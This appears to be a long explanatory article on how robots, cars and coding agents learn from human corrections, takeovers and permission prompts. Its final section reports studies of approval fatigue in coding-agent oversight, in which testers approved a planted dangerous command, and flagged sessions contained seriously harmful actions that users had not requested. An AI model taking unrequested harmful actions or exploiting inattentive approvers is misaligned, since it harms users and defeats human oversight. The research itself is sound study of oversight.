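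Testing every combination of weights would take too long during a push, so the robot uses a shortcut. It calculates the smallest force that would have produced the same changes in the features it knows, and compares this with the force the person used:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here $u$ is the person's force, $u^*$ is the smallest force that would have had the same effect, $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily effort is penalized. For example, in units where $k/2\lambda$ is 1, the smallest sufficient force might have a squared size of 1. A person who pushes almost straight down, with a squared force of 1.1, then gets a $\hat\beta$ of 10. Someone who pushes mostly sideways and lowers the cup by the same amount, with a squared force of 5, gets 0.25. That person used much more force than lowering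 the cup required, so they were probably trying to do something else.

These values mean little until the robot has something to compare them with. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes whose purpose they knew and recorded the typical $\hat\beta$ for pushes about features on the list and for pushes about features missing from it. The robot uses these records to estimate the probability $p$ that a known feature explains a new push, and multiplies its update by $p$:

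$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, p\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

With a learning rate of 0.5 and a change of 0.6 in closeness, the table weight rises by 0.27 if $p$ is 0.9 and by 0.03 if $p$ is 0.1. When $p$ is 1, the formula is the same as the all-at-once rule.

To check whether $\hat\beta$ separates the two kinds of push, the researchers asked twelve people to each correct a particular feature once. They then analysed the recordings as if the robot had known about different sets of features. Confidence was significantly higher when the set included the feature the person was correcting. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that trusted every push would have learned something false.

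Another twelve people took part in a live study with a two-by-two design. The robot either estimated $\beta$ or kept it fixed, and the person corrected a feature that was either on the robot's list or missing from it. When the feature was missing, estimating $\beta$ brought the arm's path significantly closer to the one the person wanted and made the weights fluctuate less. When the feature was on the list, the two methods did about equally well, so the extra caution did no measurable harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated $\beta$.

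As one would expect, they did not report that the robot completed or understood the task better. A robot with low confidence avoids learning the wrong thing, but it still doesn't know that the cup should be upright.

### When a missing feature looks like noise

The method can fail when a feature the robot lacks tends to change together with one it has. Bobu and colleagues found this with full demonstrations, in which people guided the arm along the whole route. They asked twelve people to keep a cup away from their bodies, although the robot had no feature for distance from a person. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every set of weights. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. From one of these paths, it inferred with high confidence that the person meant to keep the cup away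 from the laptop.

People can also understand a feature differently from the designer. The robot measured closeness to the table over the whole path, so the best path under its definition dropped to the table immediately and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead. The robot could not clearly identify what they wanted from one demonstration, but it could from all twelve together.

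Bobu and colleagues admit a more basic limit, which is that the robot can mistake a push about an unknown feature for a slightly noisy push about a known one. It then stays confident and learns the wrong preference. Adding features does not solve this and can make it worse, because the robot then has more ways to explain any single push. They argue that the robot needs many varied corrections, since a wrong explanation that fits one push is unlikely to fit all of them.

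The method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a poor model of how people push, so confidence can also fall when no feature is missing. Someone with a weak grip or an awkward reach may push inefficiently even when the robot's list of features covers what they want, and the robot will then largely ignore them. To this person, a learning robot could feel much the same as one that uses only impedance control.

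A robot could ask about a push it cannot explain instead of ignoring it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot requests a lesson when its confidence falls below a threshold. If the missing feature is distance from a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and leads it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions. The researchers call these movements *feature traces*. A neural network learns a feature whose value decreases along each trace, and the robot adds it to its list of features with a weight of zero. The robot then uses the original push to update that weight.

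On a real arm and in a simulated user study, this approach learned rewards that generalized better to new situations than those learned from full demonstrations, and it needed much less human input. It assumes that the person knew what they were correcting and that the robot's low confidence came from a missing feature. If someone clumsily pushes the arm to correct its position relative to the table, the robot might ask to be taught a feature it already has.

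People can also correct a robot verbally. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) proposes a system in which language models edit a robot's features in response to these corrections. It argues that people can use words to specify which features matter, but that demonstrations are better for setting the weights once the robot has the right features.

### When one push makes sense only with the next

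The update rules treat each push as separate evidence about the weights. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where this fails. Two robot arms carry a bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table, and a person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm towards the correct side but also stretches or squeezes the bag. The second push moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone concludes that the person doesn't care about the bag.

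Li and colleagues' method scores a whole series of $K$ pushes under each candidate set of weights:

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} \delta^{K-t} R(\xi_t;\theta) - \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{K} \|u_t\|^2$$

The first sum adds up the reward $R$ of the path after each push, and $\delta$ gives earlier paths less weight. The second subtracts the person's total effort, weighted by $\gamma$. The robot compares this score with the best score any series of $K$ pushes could have achieved under the same weights. If the person cared about both the destination and the bag, pushing one arm and quickly following with the other is close to the best they could do. The robot can therefore accept a temporary squeeze without concluding that the person wanted it.

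The researchers tested this with nine people, who each corrected the two arms five times. The robot had to identify the assigned goal from three candidates, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

| How the robot used the pushes | Correct goal identified |
|---|---|
| As a connected sequence | 82% |
| Each push separately | 31% |
| Only the path left after the last push | 53% |

Treating the pushes separately was no better than guessing. The correct goal sometimes looked likely at first, but the robot came to favour another one as more pushes arrived, because it misread each new push in the same way.

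The final path was also a poor guide in this task, because the person could never correct both arms at once and parts of the path stayed wrong. In an online test with 15 people, the final path was about as informative as the full sequence when there was only one robot to correct, but much less informative with two. The sequence method therefore matters most when a person cannot fix everything with one push. But it has to calculate the best possible series of corrections for each candidate in advance, which is easier with three candidates than with a continuous range of weights.

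### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

All these methods try to infer what a person meant after a push has changed several things. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the robot instead repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the objects around it until the motion becomes acceptable. The person does this in extended reality, where a virtual robot can pass over a virtual laptop without damaging anything.

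Dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could be the reason for the correction. If the person moves the laptop instead, the arm's path and posture stay the same, so neither can be the reason. The method extends feature traces so that a trace can also consist of an object moving away from the robot's path.

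Ngui and colleagues compared the earlier feature-trace method with several new models. Their *relational model* represents the robot's hand by its position relative to each object, so moving the laptop left has the same effect as moving the hand right, and the model can learn from either. Their *graph models* receive the layout of the scene and must learn which relations matter, including those between objects.

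In the first test, the models had to learn that the arm should not pass over a laptop. All the models learned this when the researchers moved the arm, though one graph model needed more examples. When the researchers moved the laptop instead, the relational model still learned the rule, while the graph models marked too wide an area as off limits. The earlier method could not learn from these edits because it lacked the necessary information about the scene.

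The second test put a harmless cup beside the laptop. When the researchers moved the arm away from both objects, every model learned to avoid the area where they had been, and none learned that the laptop was the problem. More arm movements of the same kind would not have helped, because every movement away from the laptop was also away from the cup. When the researchers instead moved the laptop away and left the cup, the relational model learned something close to the correct rule.

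In the third test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The researchers taught this by moving the arm, so the result is evidence about the models rather than about edits to the scene. The earlier method had no information about whether the cup was open, so it learned the same rule for open and closed cups. The graph models nearly learned that a closed cup needed no special care.

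The researchers produced all the traces themselves and knew what each was supposed to teach, so other people's edits may show their intent less clearly. Moving a laptop away from the robot's path also changes its distance from the cup and from the edge of the table, so the person may again change something they meant to leave alone. Outside a teaching session, people also move laptops to use them, and a robot that learned from these moves would have to work out which ones were related to its behaviour. The researchers plan a user study to find out when people would choose to move an object rather than move the robot.

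## Taking over from a robot or a vehicle: what the moment of intervention says

When someone takes full control of a robot or a car, a learner gets three pieces of evidence: the decision to step in at that moment, what the person does once in control, and the time before and after, when the person could have stepped in but didn't.

The decision to take over, the action that follows and the inaction beforehand can support different conclusions about what a driver wanted. For example, a safety driver in a self-driving test car that is closing on a lorry might wait, then brake hard. The decision to step in is good evidence that something had gone wrong, but the braking is a poor example of how to drive, because the car should have left more room earlier. The driver may have done nothing for the previous ten seconds because they approved of the car's driving, hoped it would correct itself or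 were looking at a phone.

People who take over also act for different purposes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, separates protective withdrawals, which only get the robot out of trouble, from demonstrations of how to recover and finish the task. It recommends that logs record what triggered each takeover, what the robot was about to do, what happened instead and how the attempt ended. Without those details, a learner could credit the robot with success on an attempt that a person had rescued. The person's action can also have unintended effects, as a push on a robot's arm does.

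### Silence as approval

Some earlier methods only trained the robot to copy what people did while in control. In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues also used when the person took over and when they left the robot alone. They assume that the person considers some range of behaviour good enough. The person leaves the robot alone while it stays in that range, even if they would have acted differently, and takes over as soon as it leaves.

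Suppose a small car drives itself for 60 time steps before its supervisor takes over. The method labels the last 15 of those steps "bad" and the first 45 "good enough", and treats everything the supervisor then does as an example to copy. From these labels the car learns a cost $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &\le B && \text{for good-enough steps}\\
Q(s,a) &> B && \text{for bad steps}\\
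Q(s,a_{\text{person}}) &< Q(s,a') && \text{while the person is in control}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $B$ is a fixed threshold and $a'$ is any action other than the person's. The first two conditions come from the timing of the takeover, and the third from the person's actions.

Spencer and colleagues chose a window of 15 steps because their model car planned its path that far ahead, so it had usually been heading for trouble for about that long when the supervisor took over. They compared their method with one that only copied the supervisor's actions. The copying method needed less human driving to get round a corner without crashing (223 time steps, against 311), but the car weaved jerkily because most of its examples showed someone recovering from a mistake. The car trained with their method drove more smoothly because it also learned from ordinary driving that the supervisor had not interrupted.

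Letting a robot carry on is the default, though, so how much a learner can infer from silence depends on whether anyone is watching. Suppose an attentive supervisor lets an acceptable path continue 95% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time. For a learner that starts at even odds, silence then raises the probability that the path is acceptable to about 90%. If the supervisor looks away half the time, silence raises it to only 64%, and if nobody is watching, it stays at 50%.

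Spencer and colleagues told their human supervisor to intervene as consistently as possible, and they acknowledge that the method depends on it. In simulation, they varied how readily an automated supervisor stepped in. A supervisor that stepped in readily kept the car out of the varied situations it needed to learn from, while one that was slow to step in gave it too few corrections.

Whether a supervisor intervenes also depends on what they think of the robot. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) describe a person taking over from a novice driving program when the car in front turns suddenly, and a person leaving a more proficient program alone on a curve because they believe it will avoid a collision. The decision to leave the program alone is based partly on a prediction of what it will do next, which could be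 wrong.

### The takeover as a penalty

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that the person's actions are worth copying. They argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well, and give the example of a safety driver who brakes at the last moment.

The robot receives a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This spreads the penalty back to earlier steps. If each step of delay shrinks the penalty by a tenth, an action that always leads to a takeover ten steps later has a value of about −0.35. A car trained this way can therefore learn to keep its distance well before the point where the driver braked.

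In mostly simulated tests, the method did two to three times as well on average as the best copying methods, and the gap grew when the supervisor was worse at the task. Most of the supervisors were programs. One typical program stepped in 95% of the time when the robot's action was worse than its own by some margin, so the simulation had built in the link between bad actions and takeovers that the method relies on.

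*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) proposes instead that people take over when a robot struggles to enter a "bottleneck" in the task and hand back control once the robot is through. On this view, a takeover identifies a difficult part of the task and shows how to get through it, so the robot should give the person's actions extra weight.

Another weakness of treating takeovers as the only penalty is that a robot collects fewer penalties when its supervisor stops paying attention, even if its driving has not improved. *Physical AI* warns that fewer interventions do not necessarily mean improvement if failures increase.

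### Stepping in when progress stalls

Spencer et al. and Luo et al. both model people as reacting to what the robot is doing at that moment. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., November 2026) tested this against real behaviour. Eight people with experience of operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, such as lifting an object or putting one in its place, for a total of 24 runs and about 200,000 time steps. Participants watched the arm through two camera views while it learned, and could take over with a 3D mouse.

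To judge the robot's actions, the researchers trained a reference robot on each task. It assigned every situation a value $V^*(s)$, which is higher the sooner success should follow. By this standard, the robot's actions were about as good when people took over as at other times. The recent trend was different, because the value had usually levelled off or fallen before a takeover. This pattern held for every participant and every task.

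The procedure may explain part of this result. According to the study's appendix, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, they would have watched for stalls because they had been asked to.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a model of when people step in:

$$
P(\text{takeover at } t) =
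\begin{cases}
p_{\text{stalled}} & \text{if } V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}) < \delta\\
p_{\text{moving}} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The model compares the robot's current value with its value $k$ steps earlier. If the gain is smaller than the threshold $\delta$, progress has stalled and a takeover is more likely. If $k$ is 20 and $\delta$ is 0.05, a robot whose value has risen from 0.40 to 0.41 over the last 20 steps counts as stalled, but one whose value has risen from 0.40 to 0.50 doesn't. Because the test uses the total gain, a robot can stall even when each recent action was reasonable, or avoid stalling despite a clumsy latest action. The researchers chose $k$ and $\delta$ to fit the human data, and based the two probabilities on how often people had taken over.

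They then tested the model on data it had not been trained on. The first column below shows the share of real takeover moments that each model flagged, and the second shows how many of its flags were correct.

| Model of when people step in | Takeovers flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has stalled | 61% | 17.5% |
| The current action is poor | 45% | 11% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |

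Stalled progress is the best of these clues, but more than four in five of the warnings based on it were false alarms. A robot could not use the model to reliably predict whether a particular pause would annoy its supervisor.

The model was much better at predicting which learning methods would work with people. Four people supervised a robot that learned by each of six methods on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success. Simulated supervisors who reacted to stalls produced the same ranking. Those who reacted to poor actions produced a different one, which favoured a method that copies people's corrections. This is only one ranking of six methods, and the simulation could match the order without matching the success rates. Still, it suggests that developers who test with the wrong kind of simulated supervisor may choose the wrong method.

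### Corrections as hints

The corrections were often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by how long the robot would need to reach the goal after it, divided by the time needed after the best action, so the best action scores 1 and higher scores are worse. Actions from full demonstrations averaged 1.91, and corrections averaged 3.16. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from success than it was at the start. Even so, for every participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in more than half of corrections (52% to 70%).

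People also often followed a different strategy from the one the robot finally learned. In the same situations, the trained robot preferred other actions, which the reference rated at least as highly as the people's. People and the trained robot both succeeded roughly 70% to 80% of the time, so the researchers think they had found different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A person who steers the gripper to the left of a can has shown one way to pick it up, and probably doesn't mind which side the robot uses. The reference robot also has its own strategy, so some of the low scores may belong to sensible alternatives it never learned.

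The researchers' learning method therefore treats corrections as hints about what to try. Each step taken by a person earns a small bonus $b$ on top of the ordinary reward for completing the task. The difficulty is that reinforcement learning passes value back to earlier steps, and the steps just before a takeover are the ones that made the person step in. To keep the bonus away from them, the method uses two *critics*, programs that estimate how much reward will follow an action. The task critic learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic aims for

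$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) = r_{\text{task}} + b \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{person in control}] + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where the indicator is 1 when the person is in control and 0 otherwise, $\gamma$ discounts the future, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action. Suppose a correcting step is worth 0.5 for the task, the bonus is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The optimistic critic values the correction at 0.6. The robot's own step just before it gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With a single critic, that step would get 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the robot would learn to value the mistake more highly because someone had come to its rescue.

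The bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer, so a poor correction should not hold the robot back permanently. On a real arm with one supervisor, the method's success rates on three tasks were 10% to 50% higher than those of the alternatives, and it required almost 30% less human effort. When a two-armed robot had to fit a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, the method succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts. The strongest alternative never succeeded, and it needed 36 takeovers during training, compared with 17 for this method.

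Unlike the robot in *RLIF*, this one also receives a reward when it completes the task, so it already has a definition of success. Takeovers help it learn how to succeed more quickly. The results are good evidence that people's corrections help a robot learn a task that someone else has specified, but they don't show that it could infer the task from takeovers.

### What timing adds to the correction itself

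In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang and colleagues at Yale asked whether the moment when a person takes over can help a robot identify that person's goal. They used 3,585 corrections from 120 people, who supervised a robot arm as it put shaped blocks into coloured holes. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following paths the researchers had planned in advance.

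Suppose the arm is on its way to the red hole and will pass close to the blue one. Someone who wants the blue hole has little reason to act until the arm moves past it, while someone who wants a green hole on the other side of the board will probably act sooner. The moment of the grab therefore changes the odds of each goal. If every goal is equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(g \mid t_c, \xi) \propto P(t_c \mid g, \xi)$$

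where $g$ is the goal, $t_c$ is the time of the takeover and $\xi$ is the path the arm was following. The researchers trained a neural network on other corrections to estimate the right-hand side.

When a person first takes hold of the gripper, the robot can use the timing of the intervention, the position of the hand and the direction of its first movement to estimate the goal. Combining all three gave a better estimate than timing alone or position and direction alone, as long as the correction began within the first 90% of the arm's path. With later corrections included, adding the timing made the estimate worse than position and direction alone. Timing also added nothing by the end of a correction, because people usually let go very close to the hole they wanted. The practical benefit of using timing is an earlier guess at the goal, which could let the robot help the person complete the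 correction.

In the Yale study, Wang and colleagues found, like Teegavarapu and colleagues, that people respond to a stretch of behaviour as well as to the current moment. The two studies differ on how much progress matters. Wang and colleagues predicted when people would correct the arm from seven measures of its motion, and for all but the latest corrections the predictions improved when they left out the distance to the goal. They suggest that people pay more attention to whether the arm is moving directly and efficiently. The results may differ because stalling is the main cue only for robots that stall. The *Q-OIL* participants watched half-trained arms that got stuck, while the Yale participants watched an arm move smoothly towards what was sometimes the wrong place.

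In a further study from November 2026, Wang and Fitzgerald used part of the Yale data to learn a score for the robot's behaviour from the moments before each takeover. The study tried two assumptions. In one, the person thinks less of the robot's behaviour at every step until they step in:

$$V(x_t) > V(x_{t+1}) \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ before the takeover}$$

In one version, people's opinion declines steadily, and in the other it rises to a peak and then drops. The steady decline worked better. A program that followed the resulting score could predict the time left until a takeover with an average error of about one second. Shuffling the scores made the predictions worse, so the trend mattered as well as the level.

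Wang and Fitzgerald also combined this score with a second one, learned by comparing the corrected motion with the motion it replaced. The pair was among the best at both predicting takeovers and identifying goals, and it worked about as well for people whose corrections it had not trained on. But a score that must drop at each step before a takeover is in effect a countdown, so it should predict the timing of the takeover well even if people's opinions don't really fall in this way. Spencer and colleagues make nearly the opposite assumption about the early steps, which they label good enough. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the scores to control a robot, so we don't know whether doing so would reduce the need for corrections.

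### Errors that build up before anyone acts

Many of the Yale participants waited until the arm had almost finished before correcting it. A late takeover is harder to learn from, because the error that caused it may lie far back in the log. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model the wait as a tolerance for accumulated error. The supervisor takes over at time $t$ if

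$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c(s_i, a_i) > \tau$$

Here $c(s_i,a_i)$ is how bad the person considers the robot's action at step $i$, $w$ is how many steps back they take into account, and $\tau$ is their tolerance. A focused supervisor has a low tolerance. Zhu and colleagues assume tolerance rises when people are distracted and when a robot has improved enough that they trust it to recover from small mistakes.

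Suppose a car starts to drift out of its lane, which adds 0.2 to the total at every step. One supervisor is watching closely and has a tolerance of 0.5. Another has seen the car drive well for an hour and has a tolerance of 1.5.

| Steps of drift | Accumulated error | Attentive supervisor | Trusting supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | Waits | Waits |
| 3 | 0.6 | Takes over | Waits |
| 5 | 1.0 | In control | Waits |
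| 8 | 1.6 | In control | Takes over |

If the car straightens up by itself after five steps, the trusting supervisor never acts, and the log contains no sign that anything went wrong. If the drift continues, that supervisor takes over at the eighth step. A learner that labels only the last three steps before a takeover as bad will then label the first five steps of the drift as good enough, so it may learn to get back from the edge of the road without learning to stay away from it.

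Zhu and colleagues' method compares whole stretches of driving instead of deciding in advance which steps were bad. It concludes that one stretch was worse than another only when the supervisors' tolerances justify it. Suppose a trusting supervisor with a tolerance of 1.5 took over in one stretch, and an attentive supervisor with a tolerance of 0.5 stayed silent in another. The error exceeded 1.5 in the first stretch and was at most 0.5 in the second, so the first was worse. If the attentive supervisor had taken over and the trusting one had stayed silent, the first error would be above 0.5 and the second at most 1.5, so either stretch could be the worse one. From many such comparisons, the method learns a cost for individual actions, then trains the robot to keep that cost low as well as to copy the supervisor.

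The method needs an estimate of how late each intervention came. The researchers asked supervisors to choose one of four levels, from stepping in after a minor mistake to taking over when a crash was already unavoidable. Supervisors can do this after the session, but they have to recognise and admit how late they were.

People supervised the driving tests, which took place in a simple two-dimensional simulator. The table shows how often the trained car crashed or left the road.

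| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts for delay (Zhu and colleagues) | 34% | 24% | 40% |
| Copies the supervisor's actions only | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Treats silence as approval (Spencer and colleagues) | 100% | 30% | 44% |

On the highway, the method of Spencer and colleagues failed in every run. Zhu and colleagues think it learned to treat risky driving as acceptable when supervisors had been slow to stop it. The method did better than pure copying on the other two roads, so supervisors' silence was not always misleading. Zhu and colleagues' own method depended on the quality of the delay estimates, and its highway failure rate rose from 34% to 58% when they replaced supervisors' reports with the delay they had asked supervisors to aim for.

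A test with a simulated humanoid robot, supervised by a program, isolated the effect of delay. The researchers trained a copying method on three equal-sized sets of corrections, and it scored 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones. They did not test the approach on a physical robot or a real road.

The evidence that trust makes people wait is also weaker than it sounds. Zhu and colleagues asked supervisors to tolerate more as the car improved, which partly explains the pattern. But supervisors also delayed without being asked to, sometimes because they failed to react in time and sometimes because they watched a mistake develop to see whether the car would recover. Wang and colleagues expected something similar in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), the study that produced the Yale corrections. They thought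 people would trust a highly competent robot until it was too late to correct it, but people tended to step in earlier with the robot that seemed more competent. Those trials were short, and participants expected a bonus for each success, so they had good reason to keep watching. Trust may cause longer delays mainly when supervision is long and dull. Either way, a learning system should not automatically treat a takeover from a good robot as late.

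### Learning a driver's preferred speed

Drivers of ordinary cars with assistance systems take over frequently, often when nothing is wrong. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) distinguishes takeovers where the system has reached its design limits from those where the driver wants the car to drive differently. Only the second kind is evidence of a personal preference, though the driver may press the same pedal in both cases.

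Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, built a system at Porsche that learns a driver's preferred speed on each part of a route. The system makes two fixed corrections to the driver's input. People react late, so it extends each pedal press backwards along the road by half its length, up to the distance covered in three seconds. People also overreact, so it then averages the driver's speed with the speed the car had planned.

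Suppose the car slows to 70 km/h and the driver presses the accelerator from the 100-metre mark to the 140-metre mark, reaching 90. The system averages the two speeds and applies the change from the 80-metre mark onwards, so next time the car does about 80 km/h where the driver did 90. A driver who wanted 90 has to press again, which raises the planned speed to about 85. The averaging limits the effect of an overreaction, but it also slows learning when the driver did want the higher speed.

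Forty-three people from the company tried it in a moving simulator. Interventions of any kind were active for 54.7% of the driving time with the standard system and 23.0% with the learning one, and satisfaction with the car's speed rose from 3.06 to 4.14 out of 5. Part of the drop in interventions comes from how the researchers counted them. The standard system did not save a driver's chosen speed between drives, so the driver had to set it again, while the learning system saved it and the researchers counted only new changes. Pedal presses, a fairer comparison, fell from 22.3% of the time to 12.0%. Everyone drove the standard system first, so practice may also explain some of the improvement.

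On real roads, it would be hard to know how much to correct for a driver's reaction delay. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that many driver-initiated takeovers have no warning or request from which to time a reaction. The study instead measures the time between the driver's first action and the system's disengagement. That interval does not show when the driver first became unhappy with what the car was doing.

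The Porsche system also learned from unintended pedal presses, and the drivers found it difficult and irritating to make the car unlearn them. Schwager and colleagues propose to classify the reason for each intervention automatically, and to change the speed only where a driver intervenes consistently over several drives. A single press may be an accident, but a driver who presses at the same bend every morning probably wants the car to go faster there.

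## Permission prompts and interruptions in coding agents

A coding agent uses a language model to write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. It may ask permission before it acts, and the programmer can interrupt it at any time. Programmers switch between these ways of supervising, which changes the log of approvals and interruptions even if what they want from the agent stays the same. Most of the published figures are about Claude Code and come from its maker, Anthropic.

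### What a prompt shows and what each answer costs

In a typical example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent is about to run a project's tests, and the prompt shows a short description, the command `npm test` and the question of whether to proceed. The programmer can approve the command, approve it and skip further prompts for similar commands, or refuse it. Most commands that only read files run without a prompt, so the answers mainly concern actions that could change something.

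Programmers approve by default because rejecting a request takes more work. If they reject it without a comment, Claude Code stops the agent until they write a new instruction. If they add a comment, the agent continues with it as guidance, so the rejection becomes a correction.

The prompt may also give the programmer little information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents ask for approval. Plans and previews of file changes give the most information, while the most common kind of prompt, a raw one-line command, gives the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so reading the prompt doesn't tell the programmer what they are approving.

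### Why people reject plans so much more often

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, which an agent can present before it edits anything. Users therefore reject plans at 13 times the rate at which they reject single actions.

Inattention probably explains part of the gap, since a long session can contain dozens of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle these prompts. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

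The stakes could matter too, because a bad plan can waste an afternoon while most commands are harmless. But a single command can delete a database, and 76.6% of the practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

A plan also contains more to disagree with, because people have views about plans and mostly leave the commands to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and which approach to take, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run.

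The problems that make developers step in are also easier to see in a plan. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A developer who has already corrected the plan may have little reason to object to the commands that carry it out.

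Users can also reject a plan when they agree with most of it. The option on Anthropic's plan prompt reads "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change. A plan with nine good steps and one bad one can get this answer, so a learner should not conclude that 39% of plans were bad. Many users who see a plan also turned on planning themselves, presumably because they intended to review the result.

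The approval rate for commands could be high because the agents usually propose commands that deserve approval. In an interview published by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, a member of the Claude Code team recalled reading every prompt and often saying no when the product was new, then delegating more as the models improved. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%. Better agents could have raised it to 97%, but so could less attentive users. Researchers need some prompts to which they already know the right answer to distinguish between these explanations.

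### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

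Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the planted command. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them were recognisably dangerous. Testers rejected about 17% of the planted commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

In ordinary use, most permission prompts are probably for safe commands, and people reject 3% of all prompts. If the testers rejected safe commands about as often, those who saw the dangerous command late in a session hardly distinguished it from the safe ones. This comparison is rough because Anthropic does not report how the testers answered the ordinary prompts.

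Fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fifty harmless prompts also give testers fair reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Habit and reasonable expectation can lead to the same click, as with the catheter alert in Singapore.

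The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, so they may have approved commands they would have refused on their own projects. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Anthropic chose which commands to plant and which figures to report, and it published the experiment in an article announcing that an automated check would replace most prompts by default, a change the result supports. The exact rate may not carry over to programmers at work.

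The same article includes some evidence from real use. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The sample consists of flagged sessions, so this is not the rate for ordinary work, but it suggests that people also let such actions through outside experiments.

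People did much better in a shorter task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent that handled everyday matters such as messages and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had requested. Yan's figures imply that participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven. These participants had good reason to keep paying attention, because they had only 18 decisions to make and more than a third of the actions should have been blocked, while a programmer may go through hundreds of prompts without seeing an action that should be.

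The survey by Wu and colleagues offers little evidence that a learner could identify careful approvers from how they behave elsewhere. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents approved without close review more often than those who did not (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents.

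Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve sensitive actions without checking them. This held for four types of action, such as destructive commands. These data are self-reported, and the developers may not have noticed every prompt they approved without reading.

### From approving each step to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

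A single change in how people supervise coding agents can explain why they both grant more freedom and step in more. Someone asked to approve each action can object by answering no, so they seldom need to interrupt. With automatic approval, there are no prompts to answer, so interrupting is the only way to object while the agent is working.

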